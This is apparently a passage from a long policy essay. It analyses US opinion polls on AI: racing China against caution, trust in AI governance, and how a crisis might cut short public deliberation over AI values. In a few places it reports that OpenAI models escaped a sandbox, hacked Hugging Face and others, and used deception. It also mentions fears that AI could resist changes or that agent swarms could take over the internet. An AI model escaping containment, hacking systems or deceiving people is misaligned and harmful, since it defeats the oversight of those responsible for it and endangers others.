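| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 30% | 54% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 43% | 34% |
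| Men | 31% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 36% |

Democrats who think China is ahead might still care more about leading in AI than other Democrats do, so comparisons between groups can mislead. But something other than the belief that China is ahead must explain why Republicans care so much more than Democrats. Republicans may have learned that winning matters from President Trump, who has said that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Age makes an even larger difference than party. Among people 65 and older, 56% called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

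### Wanting to lead and wanting to slow down

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) seems to describe a more competitive public than Pew does. RAND, an American research organization, asked 2,000 adults in spring 2025 to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Because 72% gave it at least a 6, RAND concluded that the public shares the government's view of AI as a race the country must win.

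Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the different cutoffs each organization used. A 6 is barely above the middle of the scale, and someone who chose it might well have told Pew that leading was "somewhat important", as 34% of Pew's respondents did. About 45% gave a 9 or 10, close to the 43% in Pew's top two categories.

RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China led the world in AI, and again 72% answered with at least a 6. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership was more important, but they were not clearly more worried about China. RAND therefore suspects the worry reflects rivalry with China in general. Americans still tried Chinese AI, and DeepSeek's chat program became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores soon after its release.

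Many of the same Americans must also think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. In it, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans.

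These results can coexist because respondents could say that leading is important without having to give anything up. The two views may also be held largely by different people. If Pew's 43% and AP-NORC's 64% both hold for the whole population, between 7% and 43% of Americans think both that leading is very important and that AI is developing too fast. The range can't be narrowed from these results because the two organizations interviewed different people.

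People can consistently want the United States to slow down on AI and stay in front, because it could do both if China slowed down too. Many Americans would like to bring that about. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 64% of likely voters supported restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16% opposed them.

When people rate several goals, they put caution above competition. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on the AP-NORC survey, reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many thought the same about protecting workers. About half thought it this important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer thought so about competing with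 China.

AI ranks fairly low among the nation's worries. Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 about ten issues, and AI came eighth. The poll found that 63% were extremely or very concerned about AI, compared with 90% for inflation and high prices. Many Americans will give a pollster an opinion about AI, but fewer would make it their top demand.

Opinion on AI also differs from opinion on terrorism because people see danger from both China and AI itself. After an attack, people who felt threatened could look to the government for protection from one enemy. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Someone who fears both China and AI has a reason to speed up AI development and a reason to slow it down, so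 we can't predict which they will want from a rise in fear alone.

### When the question names a price

The polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026, to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most preferred stricter rules for AI even if these might give China the lead. Republicans were less enthusiastic about regulation than Democrats and independents, but more of them favored it than opposed it.

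The firm had found much the same a year earlier. In March 2025, a majority of the 2,299 registered voters it surveyed wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. Most respondents also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress, so indifference to China doesn't explain their preference for safety.

The Politico Poll found a more divided public in September 2026. Of more than 2,000 adults, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but opinion was split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). People who voted for Trump in 2024 were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

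Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 60% of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. The two groups differed more over what to do. Harris's voters favored pausing development over continuing it for its benefits by 58% to 28%, while Trump's voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%.

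The Fox News poll from December 2025 (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*) and the Quinnipiac poll also asked people to weigh caution against speed. The table compares the downside of caution in each poll, in the words of the pollster or of an article about the poll.

| Poll | What caution might cost, or what people could choose instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% for independent safety standards, 9% against |
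| Fox News, in Balara | "rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China" | About 80% for a careful approach, 20% for speed |
| AI Policy Institute | "adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions" | 55% for shared international standards, 26% against |
| Change Research, in Swartz | "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China" | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, in Goddard | "slow down and potentially fall behind" | Split |

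Support for caution seems to shrink as the downside becomes more specific. Almost everyone accepts some delay, but fewer accept delay that helps a rival. The comparison is rough because the policies also differ. Safety standards for companies are milder than slowing a whole industry, and some people may like international standards less because foreign governments would have a say in them.

The difference in policy may also explain why Change Research found a majority and Politico did not. A voter can favor stricter rules while assuming that American companies will stay ahead. That is harder to assume if the companies have to slow down, because foreign competitors could overtake them.

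Politico conducted its interviews in September 2026, the same month that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on American AI companies to slow down together, with the support of Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Trump objected that China would gain an advantage. Voters in April had heard less of this argument, so the party split in September may partly reflect cues from Trump and the AI companies. But people had already asked for caution in March and December 2025, so they were not simply following those executives.

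Party loyalties on AI still seem loose. The political scientist Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center thinks concern about AI is bipartisan and that the public is waiting to see what politicians will do. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those who preferred one party were almost evenly divided. If politicians can still change many voters' minds, polls from 2026 are a weak guide to what the public would want after a Chinese breakthrough.

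### The same voters, different questions

The AI Policy Institute put many versions of the choice to the same 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. This makes its survey more useful for studying the effect of wording than a comparison of different polls, which can't isolate that effect because the people and dates differ too.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep powerful AI from America's enemies and maintain its strategic advantage, or give developers freedom to innovate | 71% to 17% for strategic advantage |
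| More government safety review, or no new review and a focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly | 69% to 19% for safety review |
| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
| The same ban, or mandatory safety and security measures | 66% to 21% for the safety measures |

The two rows are compatible, although an advocate of racing could quote the first and an advocate of caution the second. This is because the first question set the American advantage against the freedom of AI companies, while the second set speed against safety. Neither question asked people whether they would give up the American lead for safety. The introduction to the second question mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors, but the answer option itself mentioned only quick development.

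The ban is the same in the last two rows. Support for it fell by 42 points when people could choose safety measures instead, so most of those who picked the ban in the first pairing wanted some control over AI and chose the only kind offered. Daniel Colson, the institute's director, described a similar result to TIME after an earlier poll, in which voters overwhelmingly chose development with guardrails when the institute presented it as a third option.

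Asking people to agree or disagree with a statement produces even higher support. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This proposal is similar to the temporary ban, which only 21% preferred to safety measures, but the statement did not mention any cost or alternative.

The institute's polls deserve extra caution because its allies use them to campaign. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) presents results from January alongside a call by Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network for AI legislation. The June survey also used online panels that people chose to join, whereas AP-NORC and Pew recruit theirs more carefully to represent the whole country.

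The wording of some June questions favors regulation. In the choice between safety review and speed, the description of review listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to infrastructure, but the description of speed listed no danger that faster development might prevent, such as a Chinese military advantage. A respondent who knew little about AI would find it easier to picture what review was for than what speed was for.

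On the other hand, the institute publishes its full wording and often includes the main objection to a policy. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about it. Pollsters with no such campaign also found large majorities for caution (86% in Quinnipiac's poll and about 80% in Fox's). The institute's wording may therefore have inflated its majorities, but it probably did not create them.

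Some answers stay about the same when the wording changes. AP-NORC asked about the development of AI, while Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a question about its use. In both polls, about six in ten people said "too fast" and fewer than one in ten said "too slow".

Results by age are less consistent. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters 65 and older were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Fox also found older voters more likely to think AI was moving too fast. But in the AP-NORC survey, people under 30 were more worried than older people. The questions and samples differ, so it is too early to say whether younger or older Americans would be more willing to slow down.

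### Whom people would trust to run advanced AI

People who want strict rules for AI may not want the government to control it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey in which RAND asked about this directly. When asked how important it was for "a responsible entity" to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human ability, 78% gave at least 6 out of 10. RAND then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems.

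The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who named someone or wanted no oversight, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. The US government and private firms each had moderate support. Sargent and colleagues treat people who chose "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some may have chosen it because they trusted nobody on the list.

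For each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership, the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" rose by about 14%. A person at 10 on the scale would therefore have nearly four times the odds of a person at 0, if they were alike in the other ways the analysis measured. People more worried about China were also more likely to trust private firms, but there was no clear link between this worry and trust in either kind of partnership. People who thought monitoring was important leaned most toward a multinational partnership.

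People who are concerned about a rival tend to prefer American control, while those concerned about safety tend to prefer sharing control. This resembles what research on threat would predict, but it is a correlation from one survey, and strong patriotism could make people both wary of China and trusting of American institutions. Preferring control by the US government also doesn't imply wanting fewer checks on it.

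Low trust is another obstacle to centralized authority over AI. Fox found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC survey, only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. Trust in AI companies is also low. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in their leaders. In an AI Policy Institute poll, likely voters preferred safety standards set by the government to standards set by the companies, by 62% to 24%.

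Many Americans apparently want the government to do a job they doubt it can do well. If distrust of the government limits the effect of fear, as it did after September 11, the government would struggle to turn fear of China into support for expanding its powers.

### Messages about an arms race

None of these polls can show whether talk of a race changes what people want. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report by the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes a survey experiment that tried to find out. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race and investing billions of dollars in AI for uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

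- A senior official on the National Security Council argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The physicist Stephen Hawking appeared in an article with the same warning, calling for AI that serves all people instead of destroying civilization.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether people agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

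The nationalist article barely changed the answers. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the Hawking article had little effect, even though it warned of the same war. Musk may have been more persuasive, or the Hawking article's appeal to common humanity may have distracted people from the danger. The result could also be due to chance, since only one of the three articles had a clear effect. These results are better evidence that Musk's warning worked than that warnings about an arms race work in general.

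The experiment also doesn't rule out that talk of a race has an effect on its own, because even people who read no article had read that an arms race was beginning. It therefore compared different messages about a race with a plain description of one. To test the effect of talking about a race at all, researchers would need a group that read nothing about China. The messages also came from different people, and in Myrick's experiments on China, the source of a message sometimes mattered as much as its content.

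People's answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Of those who wanted cooperation with China, 29% also wanted more military investment. Respondents also estimated how likely cooperation with China was on several issues. Of the issues they rated, they thought it was most likely on making AI follow human values, with an average estimate of 48%. They gave cooperation against AI surveillance a 40% chance.

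A few informal pilot studies have used a much more alarming message. In one, 42 members of an online chat group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next century, such as a pause in AI development. About half first read a scenario in which they were president and learned that a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and would soon control China's military. In the scenario, their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate attack. Of those who read it, 38% authorized the strike, but as a group they rated all four kinds of cooperation as more likely than the other participants did, by 5 to 9 percentage points.

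In a later pilot with 40 Americans, the same scenario did not change support for cooperation, although 90% of the conservatives and 20% of the liberals authorized the strike. A third pilot left out the breakthrough and asked 39 people whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI. Most ended up trusting nobody. This exercise did not clearly change their views on cooperation either, perhaps because most already supported it.

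These pilots provide almost no evidence about the American public. With about 20 people in each group, two percentages can differ by around 30 points by chance. Members of an online group interested in AI are also unlikely to think like other people, and predicting that countries will cooperate is different from wanting them to. The large gap between conservatives and liberals is more interesting, because it suggests that a sudden breakthrough could divide Americans over what to do. A researcher would need a sample of thousands to test that. It would also help to ask people whether they want the president to decide alone, instead of asking them to play the president.

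### Seven countries, including China

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) provides better evidence from a larger study, a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

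People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. These figures understate the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the one aimed at safety about six times in ten. They also preferred government rules to company rules, and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as large.

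The result for warfare is the most relevant to a race. Before choosing, people read about both the benefits and the risks of AI on the battlefield. They still favored safety about as much as they did for the workplace and policing, and they preferred international rules more strongly than in those two areas. But no proposal mentioned a rival or a lead that the country might lose. "Innovation" is also vaguer than "safety against AI harms", although the introductions gave concrete examples of both.

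People who saw AI as riskier or less predictable preferred safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made no clear difference. People with high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than others did. If political leaders mostly come from this group, they may underestimate how much caution the public wants.

Of the seven countries, the preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. The 2,036 Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the difference was not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about 7% of the time. This result does not show indifference to safety in China, where support for regulating AI was among the highest of the seven countries. Like Americans, Chinese respondents preferred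 rules written by governments to rules written by companies.

People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones. In the two countries that lead in AI, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in leading countries are protecting a competitive position. That would fit the idea that a race makes people less willing to share control, but China and the United States differ from the other five in many ways besides AI, and two countries are too few to tell which difference explains the result.

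Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to say in an online survey that they favored international rules over their own government's. Americans had less reason to hide that preference, yet they were still undecided. They gave a clearer answer to the AI Policy Institute, where 55% supported shared international standards even after reading that China might go on developing AI without restrictions. The institute had compared these standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, which may have made the standards sound more familiar and less like a concession to a rival.

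## Would the public demand an end to slow deliberation over AI values?

Most polls on AI ask how fast it should develop and who should regulate it, but rarely how people should choose its values or how long that should take. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might have no interest in a citizens' assembly on its values, and someone who wants to beat China might still want one. Any answer therefore has to be inferred from people's views on other questions.

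### The closest survey questions

No published survey seems to have asked directly whether people would end such a deliberation to stay ahead of a rival. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked how far debate over AI policy should focus on science or on the public's values, and science came out ahead by 57% to 42%. That doesn't mean people want a quick decision, because science can be slow too. Only 20% thought generative AI could tell right from wrong, so few people would expect it to work out good values by itself.

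*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) sorts people's answers by the values they wanted AI systems to have or not have, and finds that apparent agreement can hide disagreement. The finding is about the values, not how to choose them. But if people agree less than they seem to, a quick decision is more likely to impose one group's values on the rest.

The closest survey question about emergency power arose from a dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, which wanted to limit how the military used its AI. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults on February 25 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 45% opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, 35% supported it and 20% were unsure.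 Republicans supported it by 54% to 29%, and Democrats opposed it by 57% to 28%.

In that dispute, the government wanted to override a company's rules for its AI on national security grounds. A public that resented such rules would probably have backed the government. However, a company's rules are not a public deliberation, and people answered during a fairly calm week, with no attack or Chinese breakthrough in the news.

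### The argument that people would demand it

The case for "yes" is a chain of six steps:

1. A sudden event happens, and people blame a rival country.
2. They feel more anger at the rival than fear of AI itself.
3. Leaders call deliberation a dangerous delay.
4. The opposition does not object.
5. People accept a quick decision.
6. The decision proves hard to reverse.

The PATRIOT Act followed roughly this path, so the chain is possible, but all six steps have to happen. If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole chain would have about a 26% chance (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If each had a 60% chance, the whole chain would have less than a 5% chance. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step leading to it is likely.

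The first difficulty is that the public may not blame a rival for building a better product, since doing so is not an attack. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, was released suddenly in January 2025, yet many Americans downloaded it and President Trump's response was mild. Nolan (2025), in *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*, reports that Trump also welcomed China's progress. A larger breakthrough might get a harsher response, especially if it had a clear military use.

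Anger would also have more than one target. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans angry about AI itself rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026, and that half felt worried. ITIF found that 53% were very concerned about other nations using AI for military purposes against the United States, and the same share were very concerned about the American government using AI for mass surveillance of its own citizens. A shock from abroad could make the foreign danger stand out, but that danger would have to compete for attention with the anger people already feel at home.

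### Who promotes the idea of a race

Leaders who wanted to call deliberation a dangerous delay could use an existing argument, the race with China. Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used this argument since 2017, when the Chinese government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It draws on a 2026 paper by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, one of whom wrote the article.

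In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a huge secret project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. He wanted billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later decided the story was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators investigating a data scandal that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

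By 2024, opponents of regulation were making the argument directly to voters. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to fight a bill requiring safety tests of powerful AI models, arguing that the bill would let China take the lead. When DeepSeek released its model, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took it as proof that Trump had been right to repeal President Biden's AI rules. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat.

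Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that some people who talk of a race sincerely believe in it. Believers and lobbyists have also used the race to argue for different policies. Anthropic cited it in arguing for keeping advanced chips from China, while the chipmaker Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

The evidence that China is racing toward AGI is weaker than American politicians tend to assume. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through existing industries and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also hasn't concentrated the country's computing power in one place, as a state-led AGI project would probably require. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race for lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also finds that China doesn't obviously talk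 or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, but warns that China may feel forced to race if the idea of a race takes hold.

Some evidence suggests that China does aim to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build it, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop it. Chinese companies spend far less than American ones, but American limits on chip sales may explain part of the gap, so low spending doesn't prove a lack of ambition.

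### The dispute over pace in 2026

The race argument influenced Washington throughout 2026, though it did not always win. In May, hours before the ceremony, Trump called off the signing of an order to set up a system for vetting the most powerful AI models. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *Trump pulls back AI vetting order* (2026), he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead".

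Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk led a last-minute push against the order, while Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the vetting, which would have been voluntary. The pressure came from a few powerful people, not voters.

In July, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. Semafor reports that Trump then floated further controls on AI, and that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for tools to "buy time to address emerging risks".

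On September 12, Amodei published the essay calling for slower development. He cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors, and warned that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet. Altman agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Musk also supported a slower pace, although he had helped stop the vetting order in May.

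Trump rejected CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within days, replying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) describes a series of posts in which he said that only China was happy about the opposition to AI. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That is an open appeal for centralized authority, though Trump offered it as a reason not to worry rather than as a response to an emergency.

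The companies did not simply want to stop racing. The Decoder describes a paper that Anthropic published in May, four months before Amodei's essay, on how the United States could keep a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. In it, Anthropic warned that a neck-and-neck race would erode safety standards. On this view, a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful, so the race is a reason to hold China back rather than to hurry at home.

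Leaders would therefore probably call deliberation a dangerous delay after a Chinese breakthrough, since Trump has already said much the same about regulation. But some of the best-known people in AI would likely contradict them. Trump has also changed his position several times, and in November he spoke of joint guardrails with China.

The opposition might stay quiet after a Chinese breakthrough, because both parties describe AI as a race. Lawfare quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by out-innovating it without European-style rules, and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Having said that, Schumer would find it hard to dismiss a Chinese breakthrough as unimportant.

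People can agree that there is an AI race and still disagree about how to run it. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) describes Senate Democrats' attacks in August on the administration's handling of AI. They have more disagreements with the president to set aside than they did in September 2001, so after a shock they might support more spending but still refuse to let Trump settle the values of AI alone.

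### Accepting a quick decision, and undoing it

The evidence on acceptance is mixed. People asked to imagine a crisis care less about a just process, and most Republicans supported emergency laws against AI companies even without a crisis. But when ITIF's pollsters asked Americans to choose, 53% wanted to let companies restrict how others use their AI, and 29% wanted to require companies to give the military full access for national security.

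Wanting the US to lead in AI also doesn't seem to make people want a single authority in charge. Sargent and colleagues found that people who thought American leadership in AI was more important were more likely to trust every kind of manager the survey listed, including multinational partnerships and the US government, compared with "none of the above". They seem to want somebody competent to run advanced AI and to be fairly flexible about who that is.

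Whether a hasty decision could be undone depends mostly on the technology. A company can now rewrite the principles behind its AI and train a new model on them, so a bad choice may last only until the next version. It would last much longer if the AI could resist changes, or if it ran so many public services and weapons that changing it seemed too risky. The people deciding might not know which of these situations they were in. Politicians could also promise to review the values later and then keep them anyway, as Congress did with most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary surveillance powers.

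### The argument that people would resist it

Fear of AI may not lead the public to demand an end to slow deliberation over AI values, mainly because it can easily make people want less AI, whereas fear of terrorism rarely makes them want less counterterrorism. In a September 2026 poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear energy, where views on regulation have shifted greatly with dramatic events and perceived risk. They found that trust in government did not affect support for regulating AI. A shock could therefore strengthen demand for rules even among people who distrust the government that would write them.

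A race also builds up gradually, whereas the largest rallies have followed sudden events. But a long series of small alarms might wear down people's patience with deliberation without causing a visible jump in a poll, and research on rallies would miss that change.

Low public trust in the government also counts against the chain. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans gave Trump poor marks for handling AI in September, up 7 points since March, while 23% approved. If people respond to threats by giving power only to those they trust, few would want to give this president the final word on AI values.

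Few people trust the companies either. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. According to LeoDex News' *Anthropic Survey*, 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, and 43% trusted independent experts. The ITIF survey let people choose only one body to trust with decisions about AI. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with just 22%, while the military and AI companies got 14% each.

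The public's preference for experts weakens the argument for "no". People might not support a distrusted president deciding alone, but they might support a panel of scientists that promised an answer in a month. They could see the panel as the responsible choice, even though it would also end slow deliberation by the public.

Party disagreement makes a united demand less likely, but it doesn't protect deliberation. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes a Congress too divided to act on AI and unlikely to pass major safety laws before a serious incident. A deadlocked Congress would struggle to cancel a public deliberation, but also to set one up or protect one from the president.

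### Three possible shocks

The kind of event would affect whom people blame and what they ask for. The table gives an estimate of the most likely reaction to each kind, based on research on other threats and on events so far.

| Event | Whom people would blame | Main emotion | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival announces a breakthrough | The rival, and the government for losing the lead | Worry, with some anger | Speed, especially among Republicans |
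| Foreign attackers use AI to kill people or cut off power | The attackers, and perhaps the company that made the AI | Anger | Retaliation and security measures |
| A country's own AI causes an accident | The company and weak regulation | Fear of AI, and anger at the company | Restraint |

A rival's breakthrough is the event most likely to make deliberation look like the problem. If China announced a system far ahead of any American one, a politician could say that the country lost its lead while it deliberated. But the announcement would harm nobody at first, few people could judge whether it was true, and American companies would have a commercial interest in exaggerating or denying it. Most Americans stayed calm in a similar situation after Sputnik, although Congress was alarmed.

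An attack would cause more anger, and it most closely resembles the events that have produced rallies. But the public's demands might have little to do with AI values. Frightened people would probably want the attackers caught and the power grid protected, and neither requires deciding what advanced AI should care about. Investigators might also need weeks to identify the attackers. If the attackers turned out to have used an American model, some of the anger would turn toward the company that built it, which would probably help the case for caution.

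A small-scale AI accident has already happened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), an OpenAI model in the Hugging Face attack escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and used deception. Engagious, a research firm, tested messages about AI risk on small groups of conservative and liberal men and women. A message that started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the Hugging Face attack and finally future catastrophes, won support for safety guardrails in every group. Focus groups like these can't show how many people nationwide would agree, or how much of the support came from describing the attack.

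However, people who want AI restrained may not want slow deliberation. After a serious accident, they might demand that the government set the rules for AI at once, without months of consultation. A desire for caution could then cut deliberation short as easily as a desire to develop AI quickly. Deliberation would be safest if the accident led to a pause in development, since a pause would remove the main reason to hurry.

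### Which majorities a shock could reverse

A modest shift in opinion can reverse a close result, but even a large shift may not reverse a lopsided one. If *s* people in every hundred switch from the leading side to the other, the lead shrinks by 2*s* points, because each switch takes one person from the leading side and adds one to the other. The result therefore reverses when *s* is more than half the lead.

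Nobody has measured how opinion on AI moves after a shock, so any figure has to be an assumption based on reactions to terrorism. After the 2017 attack at London Bridge, support for tough security policies rose by up to 0.20 standard deviations. If opinion were evenly split, with most people near the middle and few at the extremes, a shift of that size would move about 8 in 100 people to the other side. After September 11, the share of Americans who thought people must give up some liberties was about 23 percentage points higher than in 1997.

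The next table applies both shifts toward speed and government power. The first two questions come from the ITIF survey, and the third comes from the AI Policy Institute's survey of likely voters.

| Question | Before the shock | 8 in 100 switch | 23 in 100 switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply? | 45% no, 35% yes | 37% no, 43% yes | 22% no, 58% yes |
| Let companies restrict uses of their AI, or require full military access? | 53% restrict, 29% full access | 45% restrict, 37% full access | 30% restrict, 52% full access |
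| More safety review, or quick development? | 69% review, 19% quick | 61% review, 27% quick | 46% review, 42% quick |

A shift like the one after London Bridge would reverse only the result on emergency laws. A shift like the one after September 11 would also reverse the result on military access, but safety review would still narrowly win. Responses to the Politico question, on slowing down and perhaps falling behind, were already about evenly split, so almost any shift would tip them.

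These figures probably overstate the risk to lopsided majorities. When most people lean firmly one way, fewer are near the middle, so the same shift in opinion causes fewer people to switch sides. On safety review, a shift of 0.20 standard deviations would cause about 6 people in 100 to switch, instead of 8.

Opponents' lead on emergency laws is also less fragile if only one party reacts. If Republicans made up a third of adults and 8% of them switched, the national figures would move by less than three points, and opponents would still lead. But 20% of people had no opinion. If just over half of them came to support emergency laws and the rest stayed undecided, supporters would outnumber opponents even if no opponent switched.

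An accident caused by American AI would probably push opinion the other way, adding to the majority for safety review. How long any of these shifts lasted would also matter, though even a brief majority could be enough if leaders acted while it lasted, especially on a decision that would be hard to reverse.

### Whether indifference would be enough

Public indifference may be enough to end deliberation over AI values, though everything so far assumes that the public has to demand it. Politicians usually need active support to raise taxes or start a long war, because people notice the effects. A government or company that shortened a consultation on AI values might face no resistance, because most people would never have heard of the consultation.

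There is good evidence that many people pay little attention. In the ITIF survey, 56% had heard "not much" or nothing about the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and only 12% had heard a lot. A quarter did not know whom to trust with decisions about AI. Decisions can also change without public involvement. The president dropped the May vetting order within hours of signing after a few executives and a former adviser pressed him, even though polls showed wide support for more safety review.

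People do resist when AI affects them directly. Zapler reports that only 11% of Americans would want a data center built in their community, and that even Republicans oppose having one by three to one. A data center takes up land, uses electricity, and is visible to its neighbors. An AI system's values are much harder to see, and the harm from choosing them badly might appear years later, with no obvious link to the canceled debate.

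An indifferent public wouldn't defend deliberation, but it wouldn't punish leaders for continuing it either, so the choice would depend on what those leaders wanted. Continuing would be harder than stopping, though, because deliberation needs money, time and people willing to take part for years, and it can end through neglect. Companies that want to move faster already have lobbyists in Washington, while many of the people who would benefit most from better values have never thought about the question, and some are not yet born.

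Indifference is also a simpler explanation than the six-step chain, because it requires only leaders who want to hurry and a public that is busy with other things, without a foreign shock, anger or agreement between the parties. Large majorities for caution might not stop those leaders, since people can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then vote based on food prices.
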